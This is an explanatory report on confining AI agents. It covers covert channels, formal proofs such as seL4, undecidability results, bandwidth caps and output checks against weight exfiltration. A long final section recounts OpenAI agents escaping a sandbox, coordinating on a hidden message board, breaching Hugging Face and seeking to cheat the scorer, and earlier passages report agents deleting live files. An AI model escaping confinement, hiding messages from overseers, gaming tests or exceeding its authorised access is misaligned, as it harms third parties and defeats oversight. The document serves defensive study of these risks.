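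Some deletions are permanent, though. In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that mistook links for ordinary folders and followed them into a project's live files. It deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Developers discussing the case online criticised the lack of a remote backup. A month later Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage. The claim that an agent was responsible comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor".

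Restoring data also does not undo what happened while it was missing. The rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of bookings when customers arrived for their cars on a Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

Small alterations can be harder to repair than large deletions. People quickly notice that a database has gone, but a few false figures may go unnoticed for months while staff act on them and every new backup copies them. A deliberate adversary has more reason than a confused agent to make such changes. Clark and Wilson's integrity model includes regular checks that records are consistent, and an accountant can compare the records with the outside world, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse.

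A company can also make some leaks harmless. If it replaces a stolen password before anyone uses it, the thief's copy no longer works. It cannot replace medical records or a business plan in this way.

Operators can make more changes reversible by delaying them. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the route that the PocketOS agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, and now also delays the deletion of backups. A company could likewise hold an agent's outgoing messages for 48 hours, which would give someone a chance to stop a leak.

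## Whether every channel can be listed in advance

To confine an agent, an operator would ideally have a complete list of the channels out of its platform, so that each could be closed or watched. Engineers can make such a list for a small, exactly described system, and they have proved that a few systems lack whole classes of channel. Those results cover only what the description includes. For an entire company's platform, with its staff, suppliers and frequent software updates, an operator should assume that the list is incomplete.

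### Storage and time

Two years after Lampson described the confinement problem, Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, proposed a way to prove that an operating system enforces confinement. He drew on rules for computers that hold military secrets, where every file and program has a secrecy level. One rule, summed up as "no write down" in *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), forbids a program to write to anything with a lower level than its own. A borrowed program that runs at the level of the customer's secrets therefore cannot leave them in a file that the program's less trusted owner can open.

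The rule protects only the places that engineers have labelled. Finding every place that needs a label is difficult but possible, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*.

Time was a harder problem. Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with that program's own activity, so that other programs could not affect it. But programs that share a processor still slow each other down, and their users can time the delay with a real clock. Lipner concluded that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in course notes from Portland State University, 2007).

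Lipner used "covert channels" to mean channels that depend on time. Later writers also use the term for channels that run through a stored item not meant to hold data, such as the lock that stops two programs from changing a file at once.

If a company applied the military rule to an agent, an agent that had read customer records could write only to places at least as well protected as those records. This would take little computing power, but it could interfere with the agent's work, because many useful tasks move information to less protected places. A support agent, for example, reads internal files to write to a customer.

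### The shared resource matrix

The computer scientist Richard Kemmerer thought that most early methods of finding channels were ad hoc, which left engineers unsure whether they had found them all. In 1982 he presented a systematic search, the shared resource matrix. It has four steps:

1. List every resource that the two parties share, including separate attributes such as a file's name and its contents.
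2. List the basic operations that the system lets them carry out.
3. For each resource and each operation, mark whether the operation alters the resource, observes it, does both or does neither.
4. Examine every pair in which one party can alter a resource and the other can observe it, and check whether the rules allow information to pass that way.

Suppose Agent A works on confidential customer records and Agent B works on a public website. Each has its own sandbox, but both get software from the same package store. The operator does not want any information to pass from A to B. In this simplified example, the store lets both agents publish, list and download packages.

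| Shared resource | Publish | List | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package contents | Alters | | Observes |
| Package names | Alters | Observes | Observes |
| Free storage space | Alters and observes | | |
| Download counts | | Observes | Alters |
| The store's workload | Alters and observes | Alters and observes | Alters and observes |

Publishing a package uses storage space and fails if none is left, so an agent can both change the amount of free space and learn something about it. The list shows how often agents have downloaded each package. Every request adds to the store's workload, which an agent can observe by timing the reply.

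Each row has at least one operation that alters the resource and one that observes it. Both agents can carry out all three operations, so each row is a channel from A to B.

If the operator stops the agents from publishing, neither can alter the package contents, the names or the free space, so those three channels close. The download counts remain a channel until the operator hides them, and the workload remains one as long as both agents use the same store and can measure time. Giving each agent its own store would close every channel in the table, although the two stores might still share a machine.

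An operator who thought of the store only as a source of software would probably have checked the first row and missed some of the others. The matrix helps because it makes the analyst consider each combination, but it grows quickly. With 200 resources and 50 operations, it already has 10,000 cells.

However, the table has no row for a resource that nobody thought of. Crowell and colleagues say the method gives better assurance, but no guarantee, that an analyst has found every channel. They also report an objection from another researcher, Wray, that many channels have aspects of both storage and timing. An analyst who searches for the two separately could therefore misjudge a channel that combines them. The table also doesn't show how much data a channel could carry.

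### Noninterference

Instead of searching for channels one at a time, engineers can try to prove that one party has no effect on what another can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this idea in 1982 and called it noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains that one party is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards. For the two agents, a simplified version of the formula is:

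view(B, w) = view(B, w without A)

Here w is any sequence of operations by the two agents, A and B, and "w without A" is the same sequence with A's operations removed. B's view is whatever B can observe at the end. If B's view after w is the same as its view after "w without A" for every possible w, B cannot learn anything from A's actions.

The original package store fails this test. Suppose A publishes a package and B then lists the packages. B sees the new package's name, but would not see it if A's action were removed from the sequence. One such example is enough to show that A interferes with B.

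Proving noninterference is harder because there is no limit to the number of sequences. Rushby gives a version of a result called the unwinding theorem, which lets engineers check single steps instead. They first decide which states of the system look the same to B, and then have to prove three things:

- If two states look the same to B, any operation by B gives the same result in both.
- If two states look the same to B, they still look the same after the same operation has taken place in each.
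- An operation by A never changes how the current state looks to B.

If all three hold, noninterference follows for sequences of any length, because each additional step preserves what the earlier steps established.

The proof requires a complete account of what B can observe, but not a list of channels. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* identifies the implicit assumption that users get information only through the outputs the description includes. If B can measure how long replies take and the description leaves time out, the proof does not rule out a timing channel.

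Noninterference can also be too strict for practical use. If A sends an encrypted message over a line that B can see, A has affected what B sees, even if B cannot read the message. An agent that answers the public necessarily violates noninterference, because its answers affect what the public sees.

Rushby's own work addresses this by allowing information to pass only through certain components. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption component, while the address goes through a separate bypass because the network needs to read it. Engineers can prove that no other route exists, but Rushby notes that specifying what the two components must do is a separate problem. An operator who sends all of an agent's messages through a checker could similarly prove that no message avoids it, but that proof would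 not show that the checker recognises a secret in ordinary prose.

### What the seL4 proof established

Lampson's customers had to trust the core of the operating system. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents a proof that largely justifies that trust for one such core. That core, also called seL4, is a microkernel, which contains only the most basic functions of an operating system, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs.

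The team considered a computer divided into partitions, with a policy that sets which partitions may send information to which others. They proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce this policy for storage channels. The property they proved is a variant of noninterference. A partition may receive information about when the others run, because the schedule is fixed in advance, but it may receive information about their contents only if the policy permits it. A computer checked every step of the proof, so a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely.

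The team assumed that every program outside the kernel turns malicious once the system has started. It also assumed that these programs work together, have full information about the whole system's code and set-up, and can run any instructions. These assumptions cover a hostile model that writes and runs its own code inside a partition.

While working on the proof, the team also found channels, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One came from how the kernel deletes objects that several partitions can use. Another came from how it handles interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. The team closed both by restricting how an operator may set up the kernel, and then proved that the restrictions were enough.

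The result assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of low-level code work correctly. It also assumes that the compiler is correct, although Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a further proof that the kernel's compiled code matches the C code. The operator must configure the partitions properly and prevent devices from reading or writing memory directly. The team also had in mind a single-processor machine in a physically secure place.

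The proof does not cover timing channels. Murray and colleagues wrote that the kernel certainly had them at that time, for example through caches, the fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. An operator could clear the caches whenever a different partition takes over, but this would slow the machine down. The team argued that ordinary modern hardware cannot fully prevent timing channels and that an operator can only reduce how much information they carry. Their conclusion in 2013 was close to Lipner's in 1975.

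The work took about 51 person-months. It relied on an earlier proof that the code meets its specification, which had taken around 25 person-years. Many earlier attempts to build systems on formal security rules had been too expensive or too awkward to use. Dorothy Denning, a pioneer of the field, gave two examples in a speech that appears in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*. She had helped design a secure database that she decided she would never want to use. Later, her employer, Digital, spent years and millions of dollars on a high-security operating system, then cancelled it in 1990 because the expected sales did not justify the cost.

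### What no procedure can decide

Proving a system secure takes a lot of work, and no program can do that work for every system. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed this for one basic security question, whether a right, such as permission to read a file, could ever reach someone who did not already have it.

One way to describe a system is with a table that records which rights each user or program has over each object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For instance, one command might let the owner of a file give a colleague permission to read it. A right can leak if some series of commands would enter it in a cell that did not contain it before.

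The proof connects this question to the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Harrison and colleagues designed a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer that can run any program. The rights in the table represent the machine's memory, and each command carries out one step. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore solve the halting problem. No such procedure can exist, so computer scientists call the question undecidable.

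Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers a much wider range of questions. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It describes a hypothetical checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people, and a program that runs a second program in isolation, then does something harmful if the second one stops. To tell whether the first program will cause harm, the checker would have to solve the halting problem for the second. The paper concludes that nobody can build a perfect checker. It then assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could run any program on any input, and concludes that no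 procedure could contain every such machine.

### What these results leave possible

All of these theorems concern a procedure that must give the right answer in every case, so they do not prevent engineers from proving something about one particular system. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They gave a procedure for one restricted class of systems but admitted that the class was not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 proof about how hard that restricted problem is. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a more useful example, also from 1976, in which Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose security can be checked in time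 proportional to the system's size.

Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the question about rights decidable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that a general procedure for deciding it would probably take far too long on large systems, even without commands that create new users or objects.

The theorems also do not rule out a checker that approves a program only if it can prove that the program is safe. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs but would not approve a harmful one. Whether it is useful depends on how much legitimate work it blocks.

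Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs. They argue that this would not help with a superintelligence, because a system able to deal with problems such as epidemics and climate change would be too general to belong to those classes. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagree. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. It adds that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

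That second argument does not fit today's coding agents very well, since they are meant to write and run new programs. However, an operator can confine those programs without predicting what they will do. The seL4 proof applies to any program in a partition, even an unpredictable one, because it concerns only what the kernel allows to pass between partitions.

The theorems matter more when someone has to judge the model itself or the content it sends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can determine for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. It also argues that engineers could build models that provably meet it. Nobody has built today's large language models that way, so operators cannot rely on such a proof.

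### Three gaps in any list

Even for a restricted system, a list of channels can miss some if the description of the system leaves something out, a part has an unknown flaw, or someone changes the system after the analysis.

Timing is the best-known omission. Crowell and colleagues give the example of HiStar, an experimental operating system that controls storage channels well but whose design does not account for timing channels. Hardware can also add a channel that the list omits. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with additional registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. If the kernel neither read nor cleared those registers, one partition could leave information there for another, and the proof might still appear to hold. A description of a company's computers will also usually omit people as a channel, such as an employee who reads an agent's answer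 and repeats it over the phone.

An operator can narrow this gap by comparing the description with the real system, preferably with help from someone who did not write the description. Murray and colleagues consider it much simpler to check a proof's assumptions than to establish from scratch that a system does not leak. Removing equipment and features that the agent does not need also helps, because it leaves less to describe.

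The list may include the right component but describe it wrongly if that component has a zero-day, such as those that OpenAI's models used in July. According to the table for the package store, an agent that lists the packages sees only their names. But if a flaw in the store's software let the agent take control of the store's machine, the agent could use every connection that machine has. The table would not show this, because it describes what the software is supposed to do.

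The seL4 team reduced this gap by proving that the code matches its specification, but most platforms run on software without such a proof. Murray and colleagues described mainstream operating systems as "riddled with security problems". An operator who uses one can place a second barrier of a different design around the first, so that a single flaw is less likely to defeat both.

Later changes to the system can make a correct list out of date. If the owner of the package store added a comments page, both agents might be able to read and write comments there, and the table would need a new row. An update could also restore download counts that the operator had hidden. A proof that a computer can check helps here, because engineers can rerun the check on the new code. Murray and colleagues contrast this with another operating system, INTEGRITY-178B, whose proof covers a description that people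 wrote by hand. If the code changes, someone has to notice and update that description.

An agent may also make such a change during ordinary work, for instance by installing a program or starting a service that others can reach. In seL4, the operator sets up the routes between partitions at the start, and the programs inside the partitions cannot add or remove them afterwards. A company could apply the same rule to a single-purpose test sandbox that exists for a few hours. The rule would be much harder to apply on a platform where employees regularly connect their agents to new tools.

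## How much data a narrow channel can carry

An operator who cannot find or close every channel can still limit how fast data leaves. A limit on the total traffic crossing the platform's boundary applies whichever program sent the data, so it slows even network channels that nobody has identified. It does not affect data that bypasses the boundary, such as files carried out on a portable drive.

### Capacity and time

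The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, usually given in bits per second. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the theory in 1948 and showed how noise reduces capacity. Suppose a channel carries s yes-or-no signals a second, and noise reverses each one independently with probability p. Its capacity is:

C = s × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

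If a channel carries ten signals a second and noise reverses 11 per cent of them, its capacity is about 5 bits per second. If noise reverses half of them, the receiver learns nothing and the capacity is zero. An operator can therefore reduce a channel's capacity by adding noise, but some capacity remains until the signals are completely random. Many covert channels are already noisy. Crowell and colleagues expect a low data rate from one of Lampson's examples, in which a program signals by varying its balance between computing and input or output.

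The time a theft takes follows from a simple division:

time = size / rate

The weights of a large model may take up several terabytes, and each terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table compares one terabyte with an encryption key of 256 bits, a common length, and with a file of ten million customer records of 1,000 bytes each.

| What leaves | At 1 bit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
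|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | About 4 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a millionth of a second |
| Ten million customer records (10 gigabytes) | About 2,500 years | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| A one-terabyte file | About 250,000 years | 93 days | A little over 2 hours |

A rate limit can protect model weights, and a tighter one can protect bulk records, but neither can protect a password, because any limit low enough to do so would also stop nearly all useful work. A limit that protects a file of records also does little to protect any single record. At 1 bit per second, a customer's 1,000-byte record would leak in a little over two hours.

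An operator can also choose a minimum time for the theft and calculate the limit from that. If stealing a terabyte should take at least a year, the total outward flow has to stay below about 250,000 bits per second. This limit applies to the combined flow from every machine that holds a copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. Together they could finish the theft before anyone had time to react.

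### The thresholds of 1985

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, known as the Orange Book, gave three guideline rates for judging how much leakage was tolerable. For the higher security grades, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one they found.

- Below 1 bit per second, a covert channel was acceptable in most settings. Such channels were often deeply embedded in a system's design, and removing them could cost a great deal.
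- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should where possible be able to record the channel's use, so that an administrator could notice a serious leak. Recording was cheaper than removal and did not have to slow the machine.
- Above 100 bits per second, the rate counted as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as an ordinary device displayed text.

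The first threshold was a judgement about cost, and the last depended on the equipment of the day. Neither was based on the value of a particular secret. A 256-bit key would pass through a channel at the limit of acceptability in about four minutes, and through one at the recording threshold in about 43. The guideline protected large files much better, since moving a terabyte at even 100 bits per second would take more than 2,500 years.

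### Short messages

Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, objected in 1994 to judging a covert channel by its capacity alone. Capacity measures how much data a channel can carry on average over a very long time, but a short message may need only the first few minutes. They argued that a channel could have a capacity of zero and still leak something important.

A channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Suppose a channel takes one second to send the first bit, two seconds to send the second, and so on. The first n bits then take n(n + 1)/2 seconds, so the average rate is 2/(n + 1) bits per second. This rate falls towards zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero, but it can send a 256-bit key in a little over nine hours.

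Moskowitz and Kang proposed that a security policy should also include a "small message criterion" that accounts for a message's length, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. An operator would then ask whether a particular secret could get out while it was still useful, and the answer might differ for two secrets behind the same channel.

One way to meet such a criterion is to shorten the life of the secret. If a 256-bit key expires after two minutes, a channel of 1 bit per second can leak fewer than half of the key's bits before then, and nobody could guess the rest. A faster channel requires a shorter-lived key. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. That shortens the time a stolen login is useful, but a channel of 1 bit per second can leak 3,600 bits in an hour.

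Under a second rule in the report, Anthropic's sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credential is valid, so a leaked credential should be useless to a thief elsewhere. A hostile model already working at an approved location could still use it.

### Limits on outbound traffic

Model weights are unusually large for a valuable secret, so the essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total data that can leave the servers that run a model. Ideally the cap would be smaller than the weights, so that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not send out a copy.

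The difficulty is that the servers also have to send out the model's answers. The essay compares the size of those answers with the size of the weights, using a hypothetical future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. The company could compress this text before sending it, because a weaker model outside the servers could predict most of it. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

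That rate of compression was optimistic. A small experiment reported in the essay compressed the text to below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching a tenth of a bit would need further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights, so a cap that let them all through would also let a thief take a full copy of the weights over the same period. The thief could compress the weights too. But a thief would find it hard to use most of the outgoing traffic without spoiling customers' answers.

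The essay's author, who said they were not a security expert, gave a chance of about 25 per cent that a cap could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about 60 per cent that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. A later note was less hopeful, because developers had begun to favour smaller models, which are quicker to steal.

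Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where weights are kept. Security systems can block traffic that rises unusually. The limits were not yet as low as the company wanted. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed.

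In its fuller report that month, Anthropic called the limits experimental and a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. To set the limits, its engineers also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which made them better at detecting intruders.

The bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report lists them first among its notable controls and says they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The list gives no figure for the limit, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report listed the limits among ten controls and blacked out caveats on six, without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limits have important exceptions.

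In the February report, Anthropic also excludes some adversaries, including insiders with continuing access to systems that process the weights, from those its full set of controls is meant to stop. Anthropic was referring to people, but a hostile agent with the same access would be in much the same position.

### Checking the model's answers

A cap on volume applies equally to stolen files and answers to customers, so a thief may try to hide a stolen file inside an answer. Permitted text can carry hidden information and still read like an ordinary answer. Rinberg and colleagues studied how to limit such leaks when an attacker has taken over the server that runs a model, and their method has four steps.

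1. A separate gateway records every request and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it picks its words.
2. A trusted, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and runs the same model again with the same request and seed.
3. Software compares the two results and flags any token that the trusted copy would have been very unlikely to produce.
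4. If there are too many flags, security staff investigate.

The two results do not always match, even on an honest server, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. The check therefore has to allow some variation, and an attacker can hide data in that variation.

A counting argument limits how much. Suppose the check lets through only answers whose probability on the trusted server is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where ℓ is the number of tokens and τ is the allowance in bits per token. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass. If the attacker wants to send a random secret of n bits, the chance that the receiver recovers all of it is therefore at most:

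2^(ℓτ) / 2^n

With a limit of 1 bit per token, a 100-token answer has almost no chance of conveying a whole 256-bit key, but a few such answers together might convey it.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data when the check's false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check. By then the company might have replaced the model with a better one.

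These figures depend on several assumptions. The attacker may control the server, its outgoing messages and even the users' requests, but cannot alter the records or the trusted server, or predict which answers the trusted server will sample. Every outgoing message must belong to a recorded request. The attacker must also have no side channel, such as timing, and no way to carry the hardware away.

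The 2025 paper left open how an operator should combine the flags, and later tests showed that much depends on this choice. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule that raised the alarm at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. The rule missed every attack by a simulated attacker who did not know the seed, and it raised false alarms on all the honest traffic. The paper's own method, which adds up weak evidence over many answers, caught the same attacker every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the test.

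An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On two of the four models, the new method detected almost none of these attacks within 250 answers. On one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker leaking about 0.03 bits per token went unnoticed. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, the length of a long magazine article. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may be slow enough to delay the theft of weights but do not protect small secrets.

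Anthropic, which employs a researcher who worked on both papers, has begun to use the idea. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, the company also began to digitally sign all its internal token traffic so that it can detect alterations. It has so far found one rare and harmless fault through these signatures.

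Output verification is a weaker defence against a hostile model than against a hijacked server, because it detects answers that the approved model would not have given. If the approved model is itself hostile and works a customer's password into its answer, the trusted copy will probably give the same answer to the same request, and the check will find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. Verification would still help if a hostile model tampered with the software that runs it, because its answers might then differ from the trusted copy's.

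## How OpenAI's models left a sealed test and entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a series of hacking exercises. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents reached it through the one exception to their isolation, an internal service that supplied software. They then broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about the exercises. No person told them to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

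METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The test and its one exception

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs the benchmark to learn how dangerous a model could be before deciding what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI had therefore switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

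METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on. OpenAI had trained the research model, which was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent in the test had its own sandbox and should have had no contact with the others. But they could all use the package service, which could connect to the internet to download packages. Until early July, many of the agents also shared one set of credentials for this service.

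This design broke Lampson's rule of transitivity, because the package service was neither trustworthy nor confined. A shared resource matrix would probably have shown that agents could exchange messages through the service, but not that it had unknown flaws.

### Two months of warnings

The agents began misusing the package service during training, before the July tests. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents without an internet connection. The agent tried and failed to reach the documents through the service, leaving a file there. A table in OpenAI's report lists an earlier file, from April 20, but doesn't explain its purpose.

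On May 12 another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the service requesting the file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By May 26 some of them had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information that other agents had posted.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not stop either. On June 26 agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service, and the next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network. They traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue.

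Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use made the service fail. When staff investigated the next day, they found that agents had created their own account and installed software that let them run commands on the service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package software. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7.

Rebuilding the service closed the known route to administrator rights and happened to erase the messages. But less than 47 hours after the new version came online, agents reached the internet through it again. Later that day, they found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed, so the model may have learned to look for them.

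Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

### From a request for help to an intrusion

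The message board that the agents used in the attack began late on July 8. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking others for ideas. Three hours later, according to METR, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained each flag, so they could have passed by submitting these. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check, so they spent the following days trying to get past such a check.

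Their work became fairly organised. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents still sometimes interfered with each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

On July 9 agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet, and used it as an outside base. Modal's own platform remained secure. That night another agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, so the agent went through the package service instead.

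The next day an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. Early on July 11 the same agent used a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing to obtain credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. By afternoon one of them was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

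At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know which one. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

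Agents were still active in OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, some of them gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, almost two weeks after its agents had regained access to the internet.

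### What the agents took and changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company reconstructed using AI agents. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. So it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals in Hugging Face's later post-mortem add up to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. The attacking agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

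| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | METR |
| Messages and files they posted | Over 70,000 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | METR |
| Actions that Hugging Face recovered | 17,613 | *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* |
| Hugging Face workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |
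| Private code repositories altered | 1 | OpenAI |

The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They read some private data and copied part of it into public datasets. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and was still checking whether customers' data was involved. OpenAI's later report shows that the agents took data from at least one user. An agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from that user's account, which contained material from another hacking benchmark. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

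The agents made fewer unauthorised changes than their access allowed. They altered one private repository and proposed the change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached the company's live software. They also started their own programs on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

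Part of the reason may be that the agents had little use for destructive changes. At least one also held back on purpose. According to METR, it had a key that let it restart or delete running Hugging Face servers, but it decided that doing so posed "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning. It still went on using stolen credentials for other things.

### Why the agents did it

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

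Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR reports that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so models may have passed some impossible tasks by cheating.

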